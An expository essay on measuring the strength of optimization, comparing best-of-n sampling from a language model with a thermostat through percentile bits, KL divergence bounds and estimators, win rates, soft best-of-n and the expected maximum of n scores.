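# Measuring the strength of best-of-n selection and of feedback control

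## What are selection and feedback control, and what would it mean to measure them?

Selection and feedback control are two ways of bringing about an outcome that chance alone would rarely produce. A selection process, such as plant breeding or hiring, generates candidates, scores them and keeps one. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, senses the state of a single process as it runs and acts to bring it closer to a target. The body does this when it regulates the acidity of the blood by breathing faster or slower. Both selection and control count as optimization in the broad sense. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed measures of the strength of selection, and control engineers developed measures for feedback, but it is not obvious that the two sets of measures capture the same thing.

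The examples throughout are a sampler and a thermostat. In the sampler, a language model writes eight drafts of the same letter, a scoring program gives each draft a mark out of 100, and the sampler sends the draft with the highest mark. This is usually called best-of-n (here n is 8). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a reference policy, meaning the model's ordinary distribution of outputs, and a reward model that supplies the marks. The thermostat has a sensor, a heater and a rule that turns the heater on below 20 °C and off above it.

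### One path or many candidates

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection from control by looking at the space of possibilities each works on. His main example of a selector is simulated annealing, an algorithm that builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. Such a process can produce any element of the space and score it directly. Trying one option does not change how good the next one is, and only the final output matters. The sampler fits this description well, because it produces all eight drafts in full, a bad third draft does not make the fourth worse, and only the chosen draft is used.

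Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight. Likewise, a thermostat cannot heat a room from noon to one, note the result, and return to noon to try something else. Each action affects both the present and what the controller can do later. Overheating the room at noon makes it uncomfortable then and also warms the walls, which changes what the heater can achieve at one o'clock. The feedback is also partial, since the full outcome is known only when it is too late to change.

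One can judge the sampler by comparing its choice with a randomly drawn draft, but judging the thermostat requires comparing the actual afternoon with a hypothetical, unoptimized one. Demski thinks it is much less clear what that baseline should be.

He did not offer the distinction as a formal definition, and the sharper versions he tried all had counterexamples. One version said that selectors get perfect feedback and controllers get poor feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, uses noisy feedback and still looks like selection. He preferred the idea that selection is offline (only the end result matters) and control is online (each outcome matters as it comes), but this would classify evolution by natural selection as control, and he considers it clearly a selection process.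 He ended up wondering whether the words describe two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object. The sampler can be analyzed either way, because the person who receives the letter only ever gets one, which is either good or not.

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives an older borderline case. A selector in a telephone exchange tries one line after another, learns whether each is engaged, and stops at the first free one. Ashby classed this as regulation by feedback, though he admitted it was so simple as to be "somewhat degenerate". It could equally be described as a search through a list.

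Selection and feedback control can also contain each other. A chess program has to play one game well, move by move, which is a control problem, and it does this by searching through thousands of candidate moves. Engineers often find a good controller by search, for instance by training a robot's control network in a physics simulator. Ashby had already treated the design of any machine, including a regulator, as the selection of one machine from a set of possible ones. A clever search also contains a controller of sorts, because each evaluation takes computing time and something must decide what to evaluate next.

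Some definitions of optimization leave the thermostat out altogether. The entry *Optimization* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, last edited in May 2026 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans. A thermostat searches for nothing. It still holds the room at 20 °C, though, and a measure of strength that gave it zero on principle would answer the question of comparison by refusing it. (A neighbouring distinction, in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), separates behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by past selection. It cuts elsewhere: a simple thermostat makes no predictions, but it is a controller all the same.)

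### Baselines, bits and proxies

Any measure of strength needs a **baseline**, the distribution of outcomes expected without the optimizer. For the sampler, this is the distribution of a single draft. For the thermostat, it is the distribution of room temperatures with the heater left on one setting. We assume the room is then equally likely to be in any of the eight one-degree bands between 15 and 23 °C. With the thermostat working, we assume it spends half its time in the band just below 20 °C and half in the band just above. Real rooms vary less neatly, but these assumptions simplify the arithmetic.

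A **bit** is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking out one band of eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A **nat** is the equivalent unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so 3 bits is about 2.08 nats. Ashby measured selection this way, as the fall in the number of possibilities. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes $\log_2 52$, or about 5.7 bits, so someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit one still needs another 0.7 bits to reach a single card. He also pointed out that the figure exists only relative to a set of possibilities, so the method can't measure how much design a machine contains unless we specify what the machine might have been instead.

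**Entropy** is the average uncertainty of a random quantity:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The temperature has an entropy of 3 bits in the room with the stuck heater and 1 bit in the room with the thermostat. The difference, 2 bits, works as a measure of the thermostat's strength in this room, but not in general, because entropy doesn't depend on which temperatures are likely. A thermostat that held the room just as steadily around 16 °C would get the same score.

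**KL divergence** compares the optimized distribution $p$ with the baseline $q$ directly, as the average log-ratio of the two over optimized outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The thermostat has raised the probability of each of its two bands from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the divergence is 2 bits. This equals the fall in entropy only because the baseline was uniform. Suppose instead that a sampler keeps the better of two drafts, where one draft in four is good and the scorer always recognizes a good one. The chance of sending a good letter rises from 4/16 to 7/16, and the KL divergence is 0.12 bits (0.083 nats). Entropy rises from 0.81 to 0.99 bits despite the improvement, because the result is now closer to a coin toss. For best-of-n in general, the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a bound that Aminian and colleagues quote from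 earlier work.

KL divergence describes a whole distribution, but a single result can also be measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the result achieved. We will call these **percentile bits**. A result that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores about 20. A good letter from the two-draft sampler scores 2, because a single draft is good a quarter of the time. This is much higher than the sampler's KL divergence of 0.12 bits because it measures only a letter that turned out well, while the divergence measures the whole procedure, which fails to produce a good letter more than half the time.

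**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. If the room is as likely to be too cold as too warm, a sensor that always reports correctly which it is supplies 1 bit per reading. A sensor that is right nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits, and one that is right half the time supplies 0 bits.

The **proxy** is the quantity that the machine optimizes in place of the true goal. Suppose the scoring program is biased toward long letters. It gives 80 to a rambling draft that a careful reader would give 60, and 75 to a short draft that the same reader would give 90. The sampler sends the rambling draft, which is 30 points worse in real quality. A thermostat has the same problem if someone mounts its sensor over a radiator, where the air is three degrees warmer than in the rest of the room. It will hold the sensor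 at 20 °C and the rest of the room at 17 °C. Mutual information can describe how good a proxy is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses it to count the bits that a proxy reward carries about the true reward.

### Four meanings of strength

The claim that one optimizer is stronger than another could be about how improbable the result is, how much better it is, how much information went into it, or how many resources it took. People easily switch between these meanings, partly because the four quantities often increase together, though they don't have to.

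Percentile bits measure how improbable an outcome is, and KL divergence measures something close to that for a whole distribution. Percentile bits are convenient because they need only a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, so letters and temperatures pose no problem of units. But they don't measure the size of the gain. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* gives an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to reach 0.99, and a further hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

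The gain itself can be measured by subtraction. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for samplers, subtracting the expected reward of a single response from the expected reward of the best of K. For the thermostat, the natural figure is the average error, which is 2.1 degrees from 20 °C with the stuck heater and 0.5 degrees with the thermostat. A tenant cares about this error, and a control engineer would report it. But the size of the improvement depends on the unit. An improvement of 1.6 degrees Celsius is 2.9 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither figure can be converted into marks out of 100. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) encounters a general form of this problem. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how desirable they are. Multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the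 preferences it represents, so a measure that changes under those operations is suspect.

The two machines also differ in how they use information. The sampler reads eight scores and stops. A thermostat that checks the room every minute takes 1,440 readings a day, most of which add very little to the previous one. Information also limits what either machine can achieve. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two versions of Ashby's law, one for each kind of machine. The first says that the available information caps the amount of appropriate selection. The second says that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the system it regulates. Information is therefore a promising candidate for a shared scale, but it can flow out of a machine as well as in, which complicates the comparison. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026)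 defines *empowerment* as the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions and the later state of its sensors. A heater that can reliably bring the room to any of four distinguishable temperatures has 2 bits of empowerment, whether or not anyone wants those temperatures.

Resources are the easiest of the four to forget. Readers of Yudkowsky's early essays objected that his measure ignored the number of trials, and one added that on such a measure the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. A sampler with a million drafts will tend to outscore one with eight simply because it has more drafts. In his 2008 essay *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used and reserving the word "intelligence" for the quotient. Richard Kennaway, replying to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, wondered whether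 power should be a rate, in bits per second, but noted that the score would then grow with clock speed, even though running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

### Can one number rank a sampler and a thermostat?

Suppose the eight-draft sampler sends out a letter with a mark of 90, which only one draft in ten would reach. This scores 3.3 percentile bits. Suppose also that the thermostat, checked at a random moment, has the room within a degree of 20 °C. The stuck heater would achieve this a quarter of the time, so the thermostat scores 2 bits and appears weaker than the sampler.

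But the thermostat keeps working hour after hour. If each hour's temperature were independent of the last, a full day within the band would be worth 24 times 2, or 48 bits, far more than the sampler's total. Ashby's book has a similar calculation for a water bath that may undergo any one of three disturbances each minute. One minute has 1.58 bits of variety, and 400 minutes with no pattern have 634. A real room's temperature drifts slowly, so its hours are far from independent and the total is below 48 bits. How far below depends on the room's insulation, so the total is an odd measure of the thermostat's own strength.

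One way to compare the sampler and the thermostat is to treat a whole day's temperature record as a single output, just as a letter is a single output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents. It describes best-of-n as a change in the distribution of a base generator's outputs, and allows an output to be an entire sequence of interactions, provided the environment and the available actions stay fixed. The sampler and the thermostat then both turn one probability distribution into another, so KL divergence applies to both.

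It is harder to say whether the resulting number measures strength. Claude Shannon's theory of communication showed that a single unit, the bit, could measure information of every kind, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* opens with the question of whether a single unit could also measure optimization. The paper considers several candidates and leaves the question open. A useful unit would have to rank the sampler and the thermostat in a way that helped predict something about them, such as how much better their results will be, or how badly each will go wrong when the scorer gives higher scores to longer letters and the sensor hangs over the radiator.

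## How many bits of selection does best-of-n apply?

If the letter sampler writes sixteen drafts instead of eight, three natural ways of counting the bits of selection give 4 bits, 4.88 bits and 2.65 bits, and all three are correct. The 4 bits are $\log_2 16$, the information needed to identify one draft among sixteen. The 4.88 bits are the winning draft's average score on Yudkowsky's percentile measure. The 2.65 bits are the KL divergence between the distribution of letters the sampler sends and the distribution of single drafts. This last figure depends on a condition that many papers on best-of-n left unstated.

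### The winner's percentile score

If $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$, the percentile score of an outcome $x$ against a baseline distribution $q$ is

$$b(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{P_{y\sim q}(y \succeq x)}.$$

The baseline in *Measuring Optimization Power* can be as crude as counting every possible outcome once. Yudkowsky's example is shuffling the letters of a book at random until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion shuffles. Taking the logarithm makes such numbers manageable. For best-of-n, we keep a single draft as the baseline.

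Percentile bits are what statisticians call an S-value, calculated for the hypothesis that no optimizer was at work. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis were true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* recommends converting it to an S-value, $-\log_2 P$. For example, four heads in four tosses of a fair coin have a p-value of 1/16 and an S-value of 4 bits.

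Now take a single draft, with no selection at all. Let $u$ be its baseline quantile, the fraction of single drafts that get a lower mark. If no two drafts ever tie, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, adopt this as a standard assumption and argue that it costs little generality, since one can always convert marks to ranks. The draft scores $-\log_2(1-u)$ bits, so it has a chance of 1/2 of scoring at least 1 bit, 1/4 of scoring at least 2, and in general $2^{-k}$ of scoring at least $k$. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under its curve of such chances:

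$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-k}\,dk=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44 \text{ bits}.$$

A process that does no optimizing averages 1.44 percentile bits. The average is positive because the measure never goes below zero and a lucky draft can score very high. The percentile bits from such a process follow an exponential distribution with rate $\ln 2$. *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* uses this distribution to show what pure chance would produce, and compares it with 1,628 S-values from re-analyses of one body of data.

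For the best of sixteen it is easier to work in nats, where each draft's score, $-\ln(1-u)$, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. That is also the textbook model of a light bulb's lifetime, if bulbs fail at a constant rate and last one year on average. The sampler's winner corresponds to the last of sixteen bulbs to fail. With sixteen bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/16 of a year on average. Fifteen bulbs remain, and the next failure takes another 1/15 of a year, and so on until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one year. The total is the harmonic number

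$$H_{16}=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{16}\approx 3.38 \text{ nats},$$

which is $H_{16}/\ln 2\approx 4.88$ bits. The same argument gives $H_n/\ln 2$ for any n, including the 1.44 bits for n = 1.

### The KL divergence, step by step

KL divergence depends on the whole distribution of the winner's quantile. The winner lies below $u$ only if all $n$ drafts do, and the drafts are independent, so the probability is $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$. A single draft's quantile has density 1 everywhere, so the ratio of the optimized distribution to the baseline is $n u^{n-1}$, regardless of what the letters are about or how the scorer spaces its marks.

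KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the letters actually sent:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du.$$

Integrating the last term by parts gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\Big[u^n\ln u\Big]_0^1-\int_0^1 u^{n-1}\,du=-\frac1n,$$

and so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits.

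OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) presents this divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". A simple estimate is $\ln n$, because best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. The post calls this estimate roughly correct, and its error never exceeds 1 nat. OpenAI reports reaching about 10 nats by reinforcement learning (training the model on its scores) in tasks such as summarization. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

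### Why the three counts differ

| Drafts | $\log_2 n$ | Average percentile bits | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 8.56 |

All three columns rank samplers the same way. As n grows, the percentile average approaches 0.83 bits above $\log_2 n$ and the KL divergence approaches 1.44 bits below it, so each doubling of n eventually adds about one bit to every column. The choice of column therefore matters little when comparing two best-of-n samplers, unless n is small, but it does matter when comparing a best-of-n sampler with another kind of optimizer.

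The gaps come from the ratio $16u^{15}$, which reaches 16 only at the top of the distribution, where $u = 1$. A single letter can therefore contribute at most 4 bits to the KL average, and nearly all letters contribute less. The best of sixteen drafts falls outside the top sixteenth of the baseline 36% of the time, because $(15/16)^{16}\approx 0.36$. The median winner is at about the 95.8th percentile and contributes 3.06 bits.

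The same median winner scores 4.56 percentile bits. This measure is based on the whole tail above the letter and has no upper limit, so an unusually lucky winner can score 10 or 15 bits and raise the average. Subtracting a random draft's average of 1.44 bits from the winners' average leaves 3.43 bits, which is still more than the KL divergence.

This difference is related to an objection a commenter raised under *Measuring Optimization Power* in 2008. The commenter compared the measure to a p-value and preferred to divide the probability of the actual event without optimization by its probability with optimization. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 is as good. In a milder example, a letter at the 80th percentile scores 2.32 percentile bits, but best-of-16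 is only $16\times 0.8^{15}\approx 0.56$ times as likely as a single draft to produce a letter at that percentile. The two are equally likely to produce a letter at about the 83rd percentile.

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the inverse of the ratio the commenter asked for, averaged over the sampler's letters. So the 2.65 bits are the average evidence in one letter that it came from best-of-16 rather than from a single draft. For a known procedure, this seems a better measure than percentile bits because it is zero for a sampler that applies no selection.

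### When the formula overstates the divergence

The derivation replaced letters with quantiles, which doesn't affect the result as long as every draft is different and gets a different mark. Papers from 2020 onward used $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence without stating this condition. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far below it.

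Their simplest example has a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n samples are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The exact divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln 2-h(2^{-n}),$$

where $h$ is the entropy, in nats, of a coin that lands heads with the given probability. As n grows, $h(2^{-n})$ shrinks to zero and the divergence stops at $\ln 2$, or 1 bit. At n = 16 it has practically arrived there, while the formula gives 2.65 bits. At a million samples the formula gives 18.5 bits, and the sampler is still only choosing the better of two outputs.

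The proof explains where the surplus comes from. Lay the outputs side by side along the line from 0 to 1, worst on the left, and give each output an interval as wide as its baseline probability. Drawing a sample then amounts to picking a random point on the line. The rightmost of n points tends to fall toward the right-hand end of whichever interval it hits, and the formula counts that tendency as optimization. But every point in an interval stands for the same output, so the tendency makes no difference to what the sampler returns. The gap between formula and truth is the sum of these spurious contributions. (The two-draft sampler of the previous section, where one draft in four is good, is another case. It has a divergence of 0.083 nats, against 0.193 from the formula.)

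Percentile scores shrink in the same way when outcomes tie. In the two-output model, a good output scores 1 bit and a bad one scores 0, so a single random draw averages 0.5 bits, compared with 1.44 bits when there are no ties.

The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent samples are identical, which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n samples. If no output has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is small when $n^2\delta$ is much smaller than 1. For sixteen letters whose most likely wording has a one-in-a-million probability, the error is below 0.0005 nats. Once n times the probability of the best output is well above 1, the error grows without limit as n increases.

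Whole letters will usually meet the condition, but short answers often won't. With the language model Gemma 9B and prompts from the Alpaca dataset, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at about twenty samples for questions such as what the capital of France is. They also built artificial cases to see how the divergence grows. When all outputs are equally likely, it levels off once n reaches roughly the number of outputs. In another case, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off early, near $\ln 4$, while the sampler keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. It starts to climb again around n = 10,000, when the rare output begins to appear, and a smooth formula in n can't reproduce these steps.

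Hence their estimator. It uses the baseline probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that won, which a language model can compute for any text it has produced:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat d_n(\varepsilon)={}&(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)\\
&+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that the response would not appear in n fresh samples. When the response is so rare that this chance is close to 1, most of the estimate comes from the first line, and the result is close to the old formula. When the response is common, most of it comes from the second line, and the result is close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For example, if a model answers "Paris" nine times in ten and "Paris" is selected from sixteen samples, the estimator gives 0.105 nats, while the old formula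 gives 1.835.

The estimate never exceeds the old formula, and in numerical tests its average closely followed the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is always an upper bound on the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. A single estimate can still be far from the true divergence when it depends heavily on whether one rare, high-scoring output appeared among the n.

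Later work has adopted the corrected version. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the expression as an inequality when comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a KL limit.

### How often the winner beats a fresh draft

The **win rate** is the probability that the sampler's letter gets a higher mark than one fresh draft, with a tie counting as half a win. It can be calculated without logarithms, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most $n/(n+1)$. The fresh draft and the sampler's $n$ drafts are all drawn the same way, so if there are no ties, each of the $n+1$ drafts is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draft is therefore best with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the sampler's letter wins the rest of the time.

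For n = 16 this gives 94.1%, and for n = 8 it gives 88.9%. Ties lower the figure. In the two-output model the win rate can't rise above 75%, because half of all fresh drafts are also good and can only tie. Repeated outputs affect the win-rate formula less than the KL formula. Its error is at most $(n-1)\delta/2$, so it is accurate when $n\delta$ is small, whereas the KL formula requires $n^2\delta$ to be small. The win rate measures how often the winner beats a fresh draft according to the scorer that selected it, but not by how much.

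### Sampling until a draft passes

The sampler can also write drafts one at a time, with no fixed number, and send the first whose mark reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a single draft passes with probability $w$, the procedure takes $1/w$ drafts on average.

Its divergence is simpler than that of best-of-n. Letters below the threshold now have probability zero, and the probability of each letter above it has gone up by the same factor, $1/w$. The log-ratio is the same for every letter sent, so no averaging is necessary:

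$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac1w.$$

With a threshold that one draft in sixteen passes, this is exactly $\ln 16$ nats, or 4 bits. The naive guess for best-of-n is therefore correct for threshold sampling, and the two procedures differ in the 36% of cases where the best of sixteen drafts misses the top sixteenth. The percentile score is also simpler here. A passing letter gets 4 bits for passing plus the usual 1.44 bits for luck within the top sixteenth, or 5.44 bits in total on average.

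If a fraction $w$ of drafts pass, a passing letter beats a fresh draft with probability $1-w/2$, ignoring ties at the threshold. A threshold at the top sixteenth therefore has a win rate of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, and uses the same number of drafts on average. This threshold also moves the distribution further from the baseline than best-of-16 does. If we lower it until the divergence matches the 1.835 nats of best-of-16, about 16% of drafts pass and the win rate drops to 92.0%, but the sampler needs an average of 6.3 drafts instead of 16.

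Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n gives a better win rate for a given divergence, while threshold sampling raises the score more for a given amount of computing, so the better procedure depends on which is scarce. This complicates measuring strength, because the ranking changes depending on whether we compare the procedures per nat or per draft, even though both use the same model to write drafts and the same scorer to mark them.

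Threshold sampling also has an estimator that doesn't need the model's probabilities. If the first passing draft is number $M$, the estimate is the harmonic number $H_{M-1}$, with $H_0=0$. This gives 0 nats if the first draft passes, and $1+\frac12+\frac13\approx 1.83$ nats if the fourth is the first to pass. A single estimate is crude, but Beirami and colleagues proved that its expected value is exactly $\ln(1/w)$.

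Khalaf and colleagues randomize the number of drafts in a different way. Their Best-of-Poisson method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one to guarantee at least one draft, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. With $\mu=15$, it writes sixteen drafts on average, and their closed-form expression gives a divergence of about 1.78 nats, slightly below the 1.835 nats for best-of-n with exactly sixteen drafts. When marks are uniform, the method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for any procedure with the same average mark.

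### Other ways to measure the distance

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof of the best-of-n bound that also works for a whole family of other measures of how far apart two distributions are. As with the light bulbs, we can produce any distribution of marks by drawing exponential random numbers and relabelling them in a way that preserves their order. The best of n marks is then a relabelling of the largest of n exponentials, whose KL divergence from a single exponential is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Relabelling can merge outcomes but can't make two distributions easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality), so the KL divergence between the best-of-n outputs and the original ones is at most this much.

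The proof also covers scorers that give the same mark to different outputs, a case that Beirami and colleagues excluded for simplicity. This matters for a scorer that only passes or fails letters. Even if all sixteen drafts are different, the sampler can only pick at random among those that passed. If half of all drafts pass, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, as in the two-output model. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when marks vary continuously without gaps and each output has its own mark.

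For sixteen drafts, Mroueh's bounds on some of the other measures come to the following:

- **Total variation**, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, is at most 0.78. Someone who sees one letter, and thinks it equally likely to come from best-of-16 or from a single draft, can guess right at most 89% of the time.
- **Chi-squared divergence**, the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1 under the baseline, is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)\approx 7.3$.
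- **KL divergence in the other direction**, averaged over single drafts instead of winners, is at most $n-1-\ln n\approx 12.2$ nats. It is so large because single drafts land in the bottom half of the distribution half the time, while the best of sixteen does so once in 65,536 times.
- **Rényi divergence** is a family with an adjustable order, which sets how much weight the largest ratios get. The bound is 1.835 nats at order 1, where the measure coincides with KL divergence, and 2.11 nats at order 2. It approaches $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats, as the order goes to infinity and only the largest ratio counts.

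The last of these explains the naive count of 4 bits, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which best-of-16 can raise the probability of any letter. A related measure counts samples instead of bits. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence, which measures how much of a target distribution's probability exceeds $M$ times the baseline probability. Any algorithm that uses only baseline samples needs at least $M$ of them to imitate the target within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the smallest value that brings this divergence down to $\varepsilon$.

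### Softer selection

Best-of-n always sends the top draft. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed a gentler version that picks draft $i$ with probability

$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}},$$

where $r_i$ is its mark and $T$ a temperature. At very low temperatures this is ordinary best-of-n, and at very high temperatures it is a random choice among the drafts. In between, the number of drafts no longer determines the strength of selection. As n grows at a fixed temperature, the output approaches a **tilted distribution**, in which the baseline probability of every letter is multiplied by $e^{r/T}$ and the results rescaled to add up to one. Verdun and colleagues proved that the remaining KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

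The simple argument from quantiles fails here, since the result depends on how far apart the marks are and not only on their order. Aminian and colleagues derived a bound for marks between 0 and $R_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R_{\max}/T}}.$$

At zero temperature, the bound is $\ln n$, which exceeds the formula for best-of-n by $(n-1)/n$. With many drafts, it approaches $R_{\max}/T$, however common high marks are in the baseline. This can be much too high when nearly all drafts deserve top marks, because selecting among them changes very little.

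Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, get a tighter figure from the selection probabilities themselves. Their estimate for one batch of drafts is

$$\hat D=\ln n-H(\lambda),$$

where $H(\lambda)$ is the entropy of the selection probabilities in nats. If all sixteen drafts have the same chance, the entropy is $\ln 16$ and the estimate is zero. If one draft is certain to win, the entropy is zero and the estimate is $\ln 16$. If eight drafts tie for the best mark and share the probability equally, the estimate is $\ln 16-\ln 8=\ln 2$, which agrees with the two-output model.

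Phan and colleagues proved that this estimate, averaged over batches, is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n and, for any number of drafts, is less than $\ln 2$ (about 0.69 nats) above the divergence of the tilted distribution. Their numerical search suggests that the true limit may be nearer 0.15 nats. They tested the estimate on a model with only eight possible outputs, so that they could compute every divergence exactly, and varied whether the high marks went to common or rare outputs. The estimate followed the true divergence in every case, while the bound from Aminian and colleagues did not change. In a test with 1,000 possible outputs, averaging over 16 batches gave a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 tracked the expected value very closely.

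The averaged estimate is still too high for ordinary best-of-n without ties, where every batch has a certain winner and the estimate is always $\ln n$. The batch estimate measures how decisively the scorer picked among these sixteen drafts, but someone who sees only the letter doesn't know the other fifteen. To approach the true figure from below, Phan and colleagues place a letter the sampler has sent among fifteen fresh drafts, compute its chance of selection, and repeat this with many fresh sets. Sixteen times the average chance estimates how many times more likely the sampler is to produce that letter than a single draft is. In ordinary best-of-16, the letter wins only if all fifteen fresh drafts score below it, so the estimate converges to $16u^{15}$, the ratio that began the derivation of the KL formula.

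## How much improvement can n samples buy?

The strength of best-of-16 is 1.835 nats regardless of how the scores are spaced, but the gain in score depends on that spacing. Sampling more drafts adds little if the good ones all score nearly the same, but it can add a lot if a few score far above the rest.

### The average best of n

Let $x(u)$ be the mark of a draft at quantile $u$. The winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the winner's average mark is

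$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int_0^1 x(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $x(u)=u$ and the integral is $n/(n+1)$. For exponential scores with mean 1, it is the harmonic number $H_n$, as with the light bulbs. Gaussian (bell-curve) scores have no such simple formula, but John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate. For the maximum, it is $n\int x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$, where $\phi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. If scores follow a power law in which the chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge 1$, a score ten times as high is a thousand times as rare, and the average winning score grows roughly as the cube root of $n$.

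The table shows how far the winner's average lies above that of a single draft, in standard deviations of a single draft's score.

| Scores | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Growth for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.73 | stops at $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ |
| Gaussian | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 4.19 | 6.49 | $\ln n$ |
| Power law | 2.24 | 5.53 | 13.91 | $n^{1/3}$ |
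| *KL divergence (nats)* | *1.84* | *3.62* | *5.91* | *$\ln n$* |

A University of Washington table of normal order statistics gives the expected maximum of sixteen Gaussian draws, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values up to n = 200. For larger samples, such as a thousand draws, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation $(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$, which covers sample sizes from 2 to 100 million. The better-known $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is an upper bound and a poor estimate when n is small. At n = 16 it gives 2.35, which is a third too high.

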